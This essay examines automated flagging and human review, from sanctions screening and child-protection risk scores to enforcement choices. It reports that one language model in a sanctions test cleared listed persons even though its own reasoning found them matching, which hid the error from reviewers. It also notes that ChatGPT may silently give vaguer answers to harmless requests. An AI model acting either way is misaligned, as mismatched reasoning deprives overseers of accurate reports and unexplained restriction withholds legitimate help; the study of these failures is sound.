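Police who use facial recognition have the same problem with higher stakes. The software compares a face, such as one from a security camera, with a collection of photographs and returns the most similar ones. It can return a close lookalike even if the culprit's photograph isn't in the collection. Treating a match as a lead means officers may use it to decide whom to investigate but must find grounds for an arrest elsewhere.

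Showing the matched photograph to a witness is an obvious next step, but it is weak corroboration. The software selected the man because he resembles the person in the video, and the witness may select him for the same reason, so both could make the same mistake.

In New York in 2025, a woman told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Facial recognition software identified Trevis Williams as a possible match, and she picked him out of a set of photographs. Police arrested him in April, and he spent more than two days in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the case. The New York Times reported in August that Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and that his phone's location data put him about twelve miles away at the time of the incident.

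The officers could have compared Williams's height with her description, or checked where he had been that day, before arresting him. Either check would have tested the match with information that did not depend on his face. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that Colorado requires meaningful human review when agencies use facial recognition in decisions with legal effects. But people did look at Williams's photograph before his arrest, so a review rule protects a suspect only if it makes someone check evidence other than the photograph.

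### When the first reviewer is a language model

So far the reviewer has been a person, but banks have a strong incentive to automate the review. They check every customer against government lists of people whose assets they must freeze, and nearly all the resulting alerts concern someone who just has a similar name. These government sanctions are different from the institutional penalties discussed elsewhere. A junior analyst normally clears the obvious mistakes and sends the rest to an investigator.

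Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested whether language models could do the junior analyst's job. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, used open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own machines without sending customer data elsewhere. The test began with 7,103 entries from the British and EU lists and 12,200 synthetic customers, of whom 1,200 were listed persons and 11,000 were innocent. Some listed persons' records had Turkish spellings, typing errors, or slightly different dates of birth.

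Name-matching software raised the alerts, and three models reviewed each one under a written policy. A model could clear a customer only on clear evidence that he was somebody else, meaning a date of birth that conflicted with every listed date or a really different name. A swapped day and month or a different spelling of the same name did not count. For comparison, Huyut ran a simple rule that checked dates exactly but could not assess names, so it cleared customers only when their dates conflicted.

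The table shows the results after the removal of some faulty test cases, explained below.

| First reviewer | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, of 1,653 with alerts | Listed persons wrongly cleared, of 1,097 |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 298 | 0 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 206 | 21 |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 86 | 24 |
| gemma-4-31b | 7 | 17 |

The models cut the work that the rule left for investigators by between 31% and 98%, mostly because they distinguished between similar surnames. But they also cleared about 2% of the listed people, and each of those clearances could put a bank in breach of the law.

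Huyut registered a safety test in advance. A model would pass if the results showed that its rate of wrong clearances was less than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed, but Huyut then noticed that the rule had missed some listed persons, which should have been impossible. The program that created the customers had given 21 of them dates that really conflicted with the list. The rule correctly cleared them under the policy, but the scoring counted these clearances as errors. Without those 21 customers, the rule missed nobody and no model passed. Huyut made the corrected comparison after the planned analysis and without replacing the faulty cases, but that comparison is plainly the better guide to whether the models are safe.

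Each model made a different kind of error. The DeepSeek model mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, which the policy prohibited. Gemma often took variants of one name for different names. In 17 of its 24 wrong clearances, Qwen correctly assessed both the name and the date as compatible with the listed person but cleared the customer anyway, so a supervisor who read only its reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

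Huyut concludes that ordinary software should compare the dates and that people should check a sample of the model's clearances. An investigator sees every alert the model passes on but not the ones it clears, so a wrong clearance stays hidden unless somebody looks for it. A model that reduces the workload more also makes more decisions that no person sees.

A random sample may not be enough, however. Suppose that one alert in 10,000 concerns a real listed person and the model wrongly clears 2% of those. It would make one such mistake in every 500,000 alerts, and a check of 5,000 random clearances would have about a 1% chance of including one. A bank would learn more by planting fictitious listed customers in the queue, much as Huyut did, and by having people read the clearances that rest on a judgement about a name. Software could also catch mistakes like Qwen's by comparing each decision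 with the assessments that preceded it.

The test used synthetic customers and one bank policy, so the rates may be quite different in practice. The name-matching software, which runs before any review, raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed persons, so no human or machine reviewer would have seen their files. Most of the 83 had Arabic names with Turkish spellings. That is more than three times as many people as any one model wrongly cleared.

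## How reviewers behave when a machine has raised the suspicion

Huyut could count each language model's mistakes because the correct answer for each test customer was known. Human reviewers are harder to assess because an office rarely learns for certain which of its flags were right. Researchers have studied them by giving people test cases, examining an agency whose software displayed wrong scores, and running trials in which staff saw scores for only some of their cases. The results look contradictory at first. Some reviewers accept a machine's mistakes, others correct them, and some mostly ignore the machine.

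### Automation bias and selective adherence

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from medicine and aviation. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. An officer who upheld the flag on Dana despite the phone note in the file would be making a commission error.

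Findings about radiologists may not apply to benefit officers. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether the same bias appears in public administration. In their first experiment, 605 members of the Dutch public considered a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers compared how far people followed the prediction when it came from an algorithm with how far they followed an equivalent one from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, and a second experiment with 904 people gave the same result.

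This finding is narrow because the experiments tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human adviser. Participants who followed both too readily would have shown no bias on this measure. An office whose staff uphold too many false flags still has a problem, even if they would have deferred to a colleague too.

The second experiment also tested a rival theory, selective adherence, which is the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants were indeed more inclined to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype about the person's ethnic group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected algorithms to make this worse, because people can feel free to act on a prejudice when a seemingly neutral number supports it. But the effect was not significantly different when the advice came from a human expert.

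Selective adherence is hard to see in an office's overall figures, so the office would have to compare groups to notice it. The officer in the earlier example upheld 10% of 4,950 false flags, or 495. Suppose that half of those flags concern members of an ethnic minority, and that she upholds 15% of theirs and 5% of everyone else's. The total is still 495 and precision is unchanged, but about 371 of the innocent people facing a sanction belong to the minority and 124 do not.

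The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found neither bias. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, a scandal over the tax authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third experiment also differed from the second in its participants, so civil servants may have been less prone to selective adherence even before the scandal. They may also have been more careful in a survey than they would be at work, with a heavy caseload and a deadline.

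The EDPS describes a larger, less reassuring study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some participants saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not. Human oversight failed to prevent discrimination by an ordinary AI system. A version designed to be fair reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

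### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Test cases can't show how people behave when a real child may come to harm. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its child-protection hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reported families. Call workers decide whether to send an investigator. The score uses administrative records to estimate how likely the children are to enter foster care or be the subject of another report. If the foster-care score was 18 or higher, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

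The county later discovered that a technical fault had distorted the scores, mainly because database queries were wrongly returning zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score the worker had seen. They used 11,802 reports from the period up to December 2017, excluding those in which the worker had no real choice.

The workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that should have carried the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, which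 suggests that the workers had noticed real trouble.

The workers spotted many scores that were too low but comparatively few that were too high, and scores that are too high are the errors that resemble false positives. Outside the highest band, an inflated score made no such clear difference to what they did. When the fault had wrongly produced the mandatory label, workers still investigated 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all families with the label. Some of the 57% may have needed a visit anyway, since the corrected score was also only a prediction.

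De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the allegation and find the correct information in the original records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits who had never worked without a score might have done worse, but we can't tell from the study.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores, which may have helped too. With a list of reasons, the workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and never opened the records. The EDPS cites an experiment that supports the second possibility. In it, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

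The faulty scores were not randomly assigned, and most of the errors were small. The study therefore shows that trained staff can override a faulty score, but not which circumstances enabled them to do so.

### Two randomised trials in child protection

The Allegheny fault showed how workers treat wrong scores, but not whether children are safer when workers have a scoring tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested the effect on children's safety in a randomised trial in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

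Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records and found that admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. These teams investigated about as many families as before but chose different ones, with more visits to children who were being harmed and fewer to children in better health. They also investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, without a detectable increase in harm. That last finding is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

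Investigations of high-scoring children didn't increase, so the gains can't be explained by teams sending investigators to the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills looked for another explanation in the notes the teams had typed during their discussions. When the score was available, the teams wrote more about matters the algorithm could not take into account, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. The gains were concentrated in the complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history, which let the team think about the new allegation.

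This is also part of why they believe workers using the tool make better decisions than the tool alone. The algorithm predicts how much danger a child is in, whereas the team has to decide whether another visit would help. A child with a score of 19 may gain little from a seventh investigation of the family, while a child with a score of 9 whose mother has just moved in with a violent man may gain a great deal. The workers also considered fairness between groups, which the algorithm was not programmed to do.

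The comparison with automation is less certain than the main result because the study had no group of families for whom an algorithm made the decision. Such a group would have been unlawful and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated limits on how well the algorithm could have done alone, and separately tested whether a rule that forced an investigation above some score would have helped. Workers with the tool probably did better than either alternative.

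*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and in the treatment group they saw a risk score next to the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

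Both trials show that a score can help while people keep the final decision, but the scores seem to have worked differently. In Northampton the extra intervention went to the children with the highest scores, as a designer would expect, while Grimon and Mills's teams used the score to think harder about everybody else. The fall in later reports is harder to interpret than the fall in injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might have reported, so reports could have fallen somewhat even if the placement did the child no good.

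### What workers say about a score

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed 41 recorded meetings in which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some of the teams, chosen at random, could see a risk score from 1 to 20. They were told to discuss the case first, then look at the score and take it into account in the final decision.

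The teams focused on very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in between. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. The worker could have learned this from the screen, which also showed what percentage of children with each score later entered foster care, but the teams discussed only the score. The percentages might have surprised them, since even at a score of 20, only about 35% of children were removed from home within two years.

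When a score matched the team's decision, the workers said so and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never heard anyone question it. When a score didn't match, the workers usually explained it away. They argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to old reports or to alcohol, or that it didn't account for the family already seeing a social worker. Some of this was right, because the score took no account of the current allegation. But one worker said a score was low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, when the tool didn't use parents' criminal records.

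This pattern of scrutiny is a problem even if each objection is reasonable. Reviewers who examine the score only when they disagree with it will miss any error they share with the software. In the benefits office, an officer who already suspected Dana would accept the flag as confirmation, and one who trusted her would look for faults in the payroll match.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. In one, the team had decided against an investigation although the report mentioned unexplained cuts, and a score of 16 led them to look at the cuts again. The researchers also found no statistical association between scores and decisions. This is a little odd, because if the workers and the algorithm were both reasonably good at recognising danger, their judgements should agree to some extent even if nobody looked at the score. The workers and the algorithm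 may have been using very different information, or 207 reports may have been too few to reveal a modest association.

The timing of the score may also explain part of the result. The Douglas County teams had already formed a view when they saw it, so they had a decision to defend. Forming a view first protects reviewers from being misled by a bad score, but it may also keep them from learning much when the score is good.

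The recordings come from one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the workers knew about the cameras. Eiermann and colleagues also mention that in the wider Douglas County trial, workers given scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. Grimon and Mills note that the pandemic disrupted that trial and left it too small to detect effects on children's welfare.

### When an override makes the decision worse

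So far the overrides have mostly looked sensible. But reviewers can also override a system that was right, so whether their overrides help on balance depends on how often they choose the right cases to override.

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right, and that a reviewer overrides 150 of them. If she chooses those at random, she will correct about 30 wrong recommendations and reverse about 120 right ones, and accuracy will fall from 80% to about 71%. If she has good evidence and 100 of her 150 overrides correct wrong recommendations, accuracy will rise to 85%. She improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right.

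Many American courts give judges a risk assessment when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and research suggests that judges often apply these assessments unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap in incarceration rates between Black and white defendants widened after courts began using the assessments. Judges in whiter counties followed the assessments more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants. Every courtroom received the same sort of assessment, so the wider gap came from how judges used their discretion, in a pattern much like selective adherence.

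Grimon and Mills cite research on bail by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang both as evidence of questionable overrides and among the studies in which experts used extra information to partly correct an algorithm's biases. Both can be true if judges differ in what they notice. A court that measured only the average effect of its judges' overrides would then miss the few judges whose overrides improved decisions.

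However, a bail recommendation may be right more often than not, whereas only about 15% of the benefits office's flags discussed earlier were right. An officer who dismissed those flags at random would be correct about 85% of the time. The research on bad overrides is therefore a poor reason to make officers defer to a low-precision flag, and a better reason to make them look for evidence, since random dismissals also discard real breaches.

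### The cost of disagreeing

The Douglas County teams could disagree with a score and go on to the next case. In other offices, reviewers who disagree have to explain why, and Poland's employment service shows how much that requirement can matter.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories with different access to help and different obligations. People in one category could apply for a wide range of support but could lose all their entitlements if they didn't cooperate, while those in another had few programmes open to them. Advisers had the formal power to change a person's category, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The system also presented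 its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether they suited the person.

The advisers' employers had little faith in the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the government's plan to scrap it, cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. It is hard to call it automation bias when an adviser thinks a category is wrong but leaves it alone because her manager has forbidden changes. She does not trust the machine too much, so a course on cognitive biases would not help her.

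Earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely on machines. In *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) finds that public policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology also shape how closely people supervise a machine. The study does not isolate how much each influence contributed, so it can't show whether lighter caseloads would have helped more than braver managers.

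*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a Swiss experiment showing that a drawback can arise even when nothing is forbidden. The experiment involved 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers at employment offices in the canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each job seeker would be out of work, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their clients. The aim was to direct early help to people likely to be unemployed for a long time.

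In Arni and Körtner's study, caseworkers who saw a prediction that someone would soon find work were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, and those job seekers left unemployment even faster. The effect was largest where the caseworker had also expected a short spell of unemployment. Arni and Körtner considered whether caseworkers simply prefer easy clients, but when caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not put more effort into the people they expected to find work quickly.

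Their explanation is that caseworkers want to avoid blame. Before the algorithm, a supervisor who saw a client still unemployed after eight months could not easily tell whether the caseworker had been lazy or the client had been hard to place. A prediction of three months changes that, because a client who is still looking in month five makes the caseworker look bad. Caseworkers therefore put their effort where they might otherwise miss the target. This theory fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly by hiding the predictions from supervisors.

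Arni and Körtner contrast their case with Albright's work on bail, in which recommendations shielded judges from blame. A judge who follows the recommendation can point to it if the defendant commits another crime, and one who departs from it cannot. A fraud flag probably works in a similar way. If the officer clears Dana and a newspaper later discovers that she had a hidden job, the file will show that the officer cleared her despite the flag. If the officer upholds a false flag, Dana may pay the fine and never complain. The officer is much more likely to be blamed for wrongly clearing someone than for wrongly upholding a flag, so even a fair-minded officer has a reason to uphold a doubtful one.

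### Why the results differ

Two conditions account for much of the disagreement between these studies. One is whether the reviewer has information that the system lacks, and the other is what it costs her to disagree. In the benefits office, they combine like this:

| | Disagreeing costs the officer little | Disagreeing costs her a lot |
|---|---|---|
| She has evidence the software lacks | She can recognise a false flag and is free to dismiss it | She may recognise a false flag and uphold it anyway |
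| She has only the software's data | She overrides on instinct and may make matters worse | She confirms nearly everything |

The teams in Grimon and Mills's study belong in the top left. They had the current allegation and colleagues in the room, and nobody penalised them for ignoring the score. Allegheny's workers had similar information but needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the highest scores. They still did so in about a third of those cases, so a moderate obstacle doesn't stop people who have good evidence. The Polish advisers belong on the right. They could meet the person the algorithm had classified, but this was not much use if a manager had prohibited changes to the classification.

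Douglas County fits this pattern less well because the score made almost no difference there, even though its teams had both extra information and the freedom to override the score. These two conditions may keep reviewers from deferring to a bad score, but they don't guarantee that reviewers will learn from a good one. Extra information doesn't always help either. Kentucky's judges could see the defendant's race, and their overrides would have been fairer if they had not responded to it.

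The table is a hypothesis that fits the studies, which also differ in country, stakes and other ways. None of them separately varied what information reviewers had and how hard it was to disagree. An agency could do so fairly cheaply by giving half of its officers access to the call notes and requiring a separately chosen half to get a countersignature for clearances.

### From investigations to sanctions

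Most of these trials concern investigations and services, and none of the field trials tested whether reviewers can tell guilty people from innocent ones before a penalty. That limits what a benefits office or university can learn from them.

Child-protection teams can make only a limited number of visits. In both Allegheny County and Grimon and Mills's trial, the overall rate of investigation hardly changed, but the score helped staff choose better which families to investigate. They could do this by ranking families, without deciding what had happened in any of them. But whether Dana broke a rule doesn't depend on how many other claimants did, so a tool that helps staff rank cases may not help them decide whether the evidence against one person is good enough.

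Child protection and institutional sanctions also differ in which mistake reviewers most need to avoid. Hotline workers most fear failing to visit a child in danger, which may be why Allegheny's staff caught more scores that were too low than too high. Before a sanction, the reviewer's main task is to catch flags that should never have been raised, and the evidence from the child-protection studies is least encouraging on that task. Their outcome measures also focus on missed danger, since hospital records show harm that investigators failed to prevent but not the distress of a family that had done nothing wrong.

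De-Arteaga and colleagues also distinguish between diagnosis and forecasting. Most research on automation bias has looked at diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an aircraft system has failed. Much of the research in which people distrust algorithms has looked at forecasts, such as how a student will perform or whether a defendant will reoffend. Child-protection scores are forecasts, and workers can reasonably think they know the family better. A fraud flag is closer to a diagnosis because it concerns something that has either happened or not. Officers may therefore defer to it more than the child-protection studies suggest.

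Foster care is the outcome closest to a penalty in the two child-protection trials. Losing a child is worse for a parent than a fine, and Baron and colleagues found that access to scores increased placements among the children at highest risk. But an agency places a child in foster care to protect the child and does not have to find that the parents broke a rule, so the trial could not show how often such a finding would have been wrong.

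The evidence on punishment itself is thin. The EDPS describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the rating. Judging whether they followed it too often would require knowing how often it was right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of sentencing in Maryland by Bushway, Owens and Piehl. People had made arithmetical mistakes in working out the recommended sentences, so some recommendations were too high and others too low. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly severe. These reviewers leaned towards the person facing the penalty, but they were experienced judges who sentenced in open court and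 saw the recommendation after guilt had been established.

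## The range of responses, from no action to formal procedure

Most reviewers in those studies had two options, such as sending an investigator or not. An office with a flag usually has about nine, from deleting the flag to calling the police. The options in between are easy to forget, and they suit the many cases where an officer has too little evidence to punish anyone but would be uneasy doing nothing.

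### Responses that accuse nobody

An officer can close a flag and delete it, which protects the privacy of someone the office has no reason to pursue. She needs only enough evidence to see that the flag is unfounded, for example that the "phone" in a driver's hand is a wallet. This does an innocent person no harm if the deletion really happens. The Australian state of Victoria has roadside cameras much like Queensland's, and its regulations give the authorities 24 hours to delete an image that the software rejects and 30 days to delete one that a later reviewer rejects. VAGO's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the state's auditor, found that the justice department had kept some images for too long while it tested the software's accuracy. The department's contractor, Jenoptik, had also been archiving images in its backups for seven years.

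Sometimes the reviewer should close the flag but keep a record, so that another match next month doesn't restart the enquiry. She needs the same evidence as for deletion, plus a written reason. A later reader could see the flag but miss the clearance, which could harm an innocent person, so both belong in the same entry, with a date for deleting it. A record can also protect people. The autistic student, for example, had a good answer to a second AI-writing flag because the first had been cleared.

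Watching means collecting more information about someone before deciding whether to contact them. It makes sense when a single event is weak evidence but a repeat would be stronger. The officer should be able to say what she is looking for and when she will stop. An innocent person who is watched loses some privacy and can't object, because she doesn't know about it. Software can do a mild form of this by itself. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT may become more cautious, even when answering questions that look harmless, if a user's recent conversations contain signs of possible violence. A crime novelist could therefore get vaguer answers without learning why.

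A request for information suits a specific discrepancy that the person can probably explain. It requires no other evidence, and it takes an innocent person some time and causes some worry. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, compares tax returns with what employers and banks report. If the figures differ, it sends a CP2000 notice setting out the difference and asks the taxpayer to agree or explain, usually within 30 days. The notice is not a bill, but if the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS goes on to charge the extra tax, so someone who has just moved house can be charged before reading the notice.

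An offer of help or advice needs less evidence than any other response that reaches the person, because it involves no accusation. It is meant to fix the probable cause of the flag, such as a confusing form or an unfamiliar rule. An innocent person loses a minute and may feel mildly insulted. Victoria did something similar when its camera programme started on 31 March 2023. For the first three months, it sent advisory letters instead of fines to people caught on their phones or without a proper seatbelt.

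### Responses that accuse or restrict

In a warning, the institution tells someone that it believes she broke a rule and what will happen if she does it again. A warning needs a finding, even a quick one, because it will count against her later. Someone who ignores a mistaken warning may discover months later that it counted as her first offense.

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and only after a warning. The platform must judge each case separately, considering how many illegal items the user posted, what share of the user's posts they made up, how serious they were and, where it can tell, what the user intended. The share helps distinguish carelessness (five illegal posts out of 20,000, for example) from purpose (five out of six).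 People who keep sending the platform baseless complaints get the same protection, including a warning before it stops processing their complaints.

A provisional measure prevents further loss while the office checks the flag. It needs a specific suspicion and a reason why the check can't come first. The harm to an innocent person can be severe, as British families found in 2025 when the tax authority stopped their Child Benefit over incomplete travel records.

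A formal procedure establishes what happened. An office should have corroboration before it opens one, because even someone it clears will have spent weeks or months under an allegation. The nursing student at the Australian Catholic University waited six months for an outcome.

Referral to the police or a regulator brings in a body with powers that the institution lacks, such as searching a house. How much evidence a referral requires depends on the danger. The institution can't take back a referral that turns out to be wrong. American banks send the government suspicious activity reports about customers who may be laundering money, and the law forbids the banks to tell the customer, so an innocent customer has no chance to explain the payments.

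This order is only rough. A hold on someone's wages may hurt her more than a formal procedure that doesn't affect her pay, and one flag can trigger several responses at once. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, describes what happens when OpenAI's systems flag a user for seeking sexual material involving children. ChatGPT removes the conversation, pauses the user's access for 24 hours, explains the harm and points to specialist support services. Further violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the police. If no person reviews the flag before the pause, the pause is hard to see as anything but a short automated sanction.

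### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known argument for starting gently comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They arranged a regulator's possible responses to a firm as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent revocation.

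The regulator normally begins at the base of the pyramid, moves up if the firm refuses to cooperate, and moves back down once it cooperates. The width of each layer shows how often the regulator uses it. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the rarely used sanctions at the tip make the milder measures at the base effective, because a firm takes a polite request more seriously if it knows what may follow. They also thought that regulators who begin with punishment lose the goodwill of the many firms that would have complied anyway.

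The main objection to the pyramid is that the first breach caught goes unpunished. If the regulator catches one breach in ten and responds to the first catch with only a warning, an offender will on average get away with nine breaches before the warning and another nine before the first penalty. This is tolerable for late forms but much worse when a single breach can kill somebody, since the regulator may never get a second chance to be firmer. A defender of the pyramid can reply that the regulator should start with a stronger response to such breaches. This is sensible, but the regulator must be able to recognise them in advance.

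Victoria and Article 23 are both lenient at first, but in different ways. In Victoria, leniency depended on the date. Drivers whom the cameras caught in May 2023 got a letter, and those caught in July got a fine, even for a first offence. Under Article 23, each user gets her own warning, no matter when she starts posting. Victoria's approach is cheaper and gives drivers less to exploit, because they all knew or could have known when the leniency would end. But a driver who moves to the state a year later gets no leniency.

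Nobody can tell whether Victoria's letters worked, because the state collected no baseline data on accidents linked to phones and seatbelts, or on public attitudes, before the programme began. Between July 2023 and September 2025, the state issued 188,493 fines, and the share of road users breaking phone and seatbelt rules fell from 0.69% to 0.47%. But the business case had forecast that non-compliance would halve roughly every year, which would have brought it to about 0.17%. VAGO also reports that about half of survey respondents admitted using a phone while driving in 2022, and that the proportion was unchanged in 2024.

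The pyramid is also a problem to apply to flags, because Ayres and Braithwaite assumed a regulator that knows the firm has breached a rule and can see how it reacts. An office with only a flag doesn't know whether there was a breach, or how the person is reacting to having committed one. If it goes up one step per flag, it will escalate against the people its software keeps misreading. If an AI-writing detector wrongly flagged 5% of honest essays at random, only one honest student in 8,000 would get three false flags in a row. But for a student whose style it misreads half the time, the chance is one in eight. An office should therefore move up only when it has made a finding. It should also remember that it can't distinguish an innocent person's denials from a guilty person's refusal to cooperate by behavior alone.

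### How sure an office has to be

A simple rule from decision theory connects the weight of a response to the evidence it needs. Let p be the probability that the person broke the rule, B the benefit of acting against a real breach, and C the harm of acting against an innocent person. Acting gives an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

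Here are three examples with invented values. The last column gives the expected benefit minus the expected harm when the office is 95% sure.

| Response | Harm to an innocent person (C) | Benefit if the breach is real (B) | Act above | Net benefit at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry letter | 1 | 4 | 20% | 3.75 |
| Suspension | 10 | 10 | 50% | 9 |
| Dismissal | 90 | 10 | 90% | 5 |

Only about 15% of flags were right at the benefits office discussed earlier, so by these thresholds a flag alone doesn't justify even an enquiry letter. An officer who first spent two minutes ruling out the obvious mistakes might well raise the probability above 20%. The software's strict setting would also raise it above 20%, since 41% of flags were right at that setting. Once the careful officer had upheld a flag, the probability was 63%, which is enough for a suspension but far too low for a dismissal.

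A university that must prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, a familiar legal standard, acts when guilt is more than 50% likely. Under the rule, that threshold is right only if punishing an innocent student is exactly as bad as letting a guilty one off, and many people would say that punishing an innocent student is worse.

The rule can mislead because it compares each response only with doing nothing. At 95%, dismissal passes its test, but the table shows that suspension does more good. On these numbers, suspension is better than dismissal at every probability below 100%, because it brings the same benefit and does less harm. An employer who wants to justify a dismissal has to show that it achieves something a suspension would not. Similarly, suspension passes its test at 50%, but the enquiry letter is the better choice until the probability reaches 60%.

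It also treats every response as final. Much of an enquiry letter's value lies in the answer, which may change the probability from 30% to 2% or to 90%. An office that counted this value would give letters a higher B and send more of them.

The values of B and C are harder to get right than the arithmetic, because the institution chooses them while somebody else bears the harm, and because they differ between people. Suspending pay may do 10 units of harm to an employee with savings but 40 to one who is a week from eviction, which raises the threshold from 50% to 80%. An office that uses one average value for everybody will suspend poor employees' pay too readily.

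Even with accurate estimates of B and C, the rule leaves out what an institution owes an individual. Suppose 91 of the 100 people on a warehouse's night shift have been stealing stock, but the employer doesn't know which 91. The probability of guilt is 91% for each person, so under the rule the employer should dismiss all 100, including nine honest workers about whom it knows only that they work nights. Most people would find this outrageous. They would want the employer to have evidence about each person and to hear that person's response, however high the probability.

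### Holds on payments and accounts

Banks block suspicious payments in seconds because a thief can move stolen money through several accounts and withdraw it before an analyst has opened the file, and the bank may never get it back. Waiting a week would in effect let the payment through, whereas an officer who suspects Dana of hiding a job can wait that long for her reply.

Some scams call for a longer hold. The customer makes the payment herself because a criminal has persuaded her that her savings are in danger or that her grandson is in jail, so checking her identity won't reveal the fraud. *From controls to care* (Ibberson, 2026) recommends delays of 24 to 72 hours for payments such as first-time wires, new payees and cryptocurrency transfers. The delay interrupts the scammer's pressure and gives staff time to ask what the payment is for. They may notice that she is whispering, or that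 somebody on another phone is telling her what to say.

Ibberson, who manages fraud policy at the American Bankers Association, wants banks to treat a missed scam as worse than a delayed honest payment. "False positives are recoverable," she writes, while missed frauds often are not. If missing a scam is four times as bad as delaying an honest payment, a bank should delay any payment with more than a 20% chance of being a scam, so most of the payments it delays could be honest. That seems reasonable for a transfer to a new investment account, but less so for the deposit on a house, because a buyer who pays two days late can lose the house and the bank can't reverse that.

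A hold also does more harm the longer it lasts, which is how it becomes a punishment in effect. Suppose that keeping an honest customer's money overnight does her 1 unit of harm and that stopping a real theft is worth 9. The bank can justify the hold if the probability of theft is at least 10%. Two weeks later she has missed her rent, and another week without the money would do her 21 units of harm. The bank now needs to be at least 70% sure, though it may know no more than it did on the first night. If it keeps the money anyway, or will release it only once she proves her innocence, it is treating her as if it had established her guilt.

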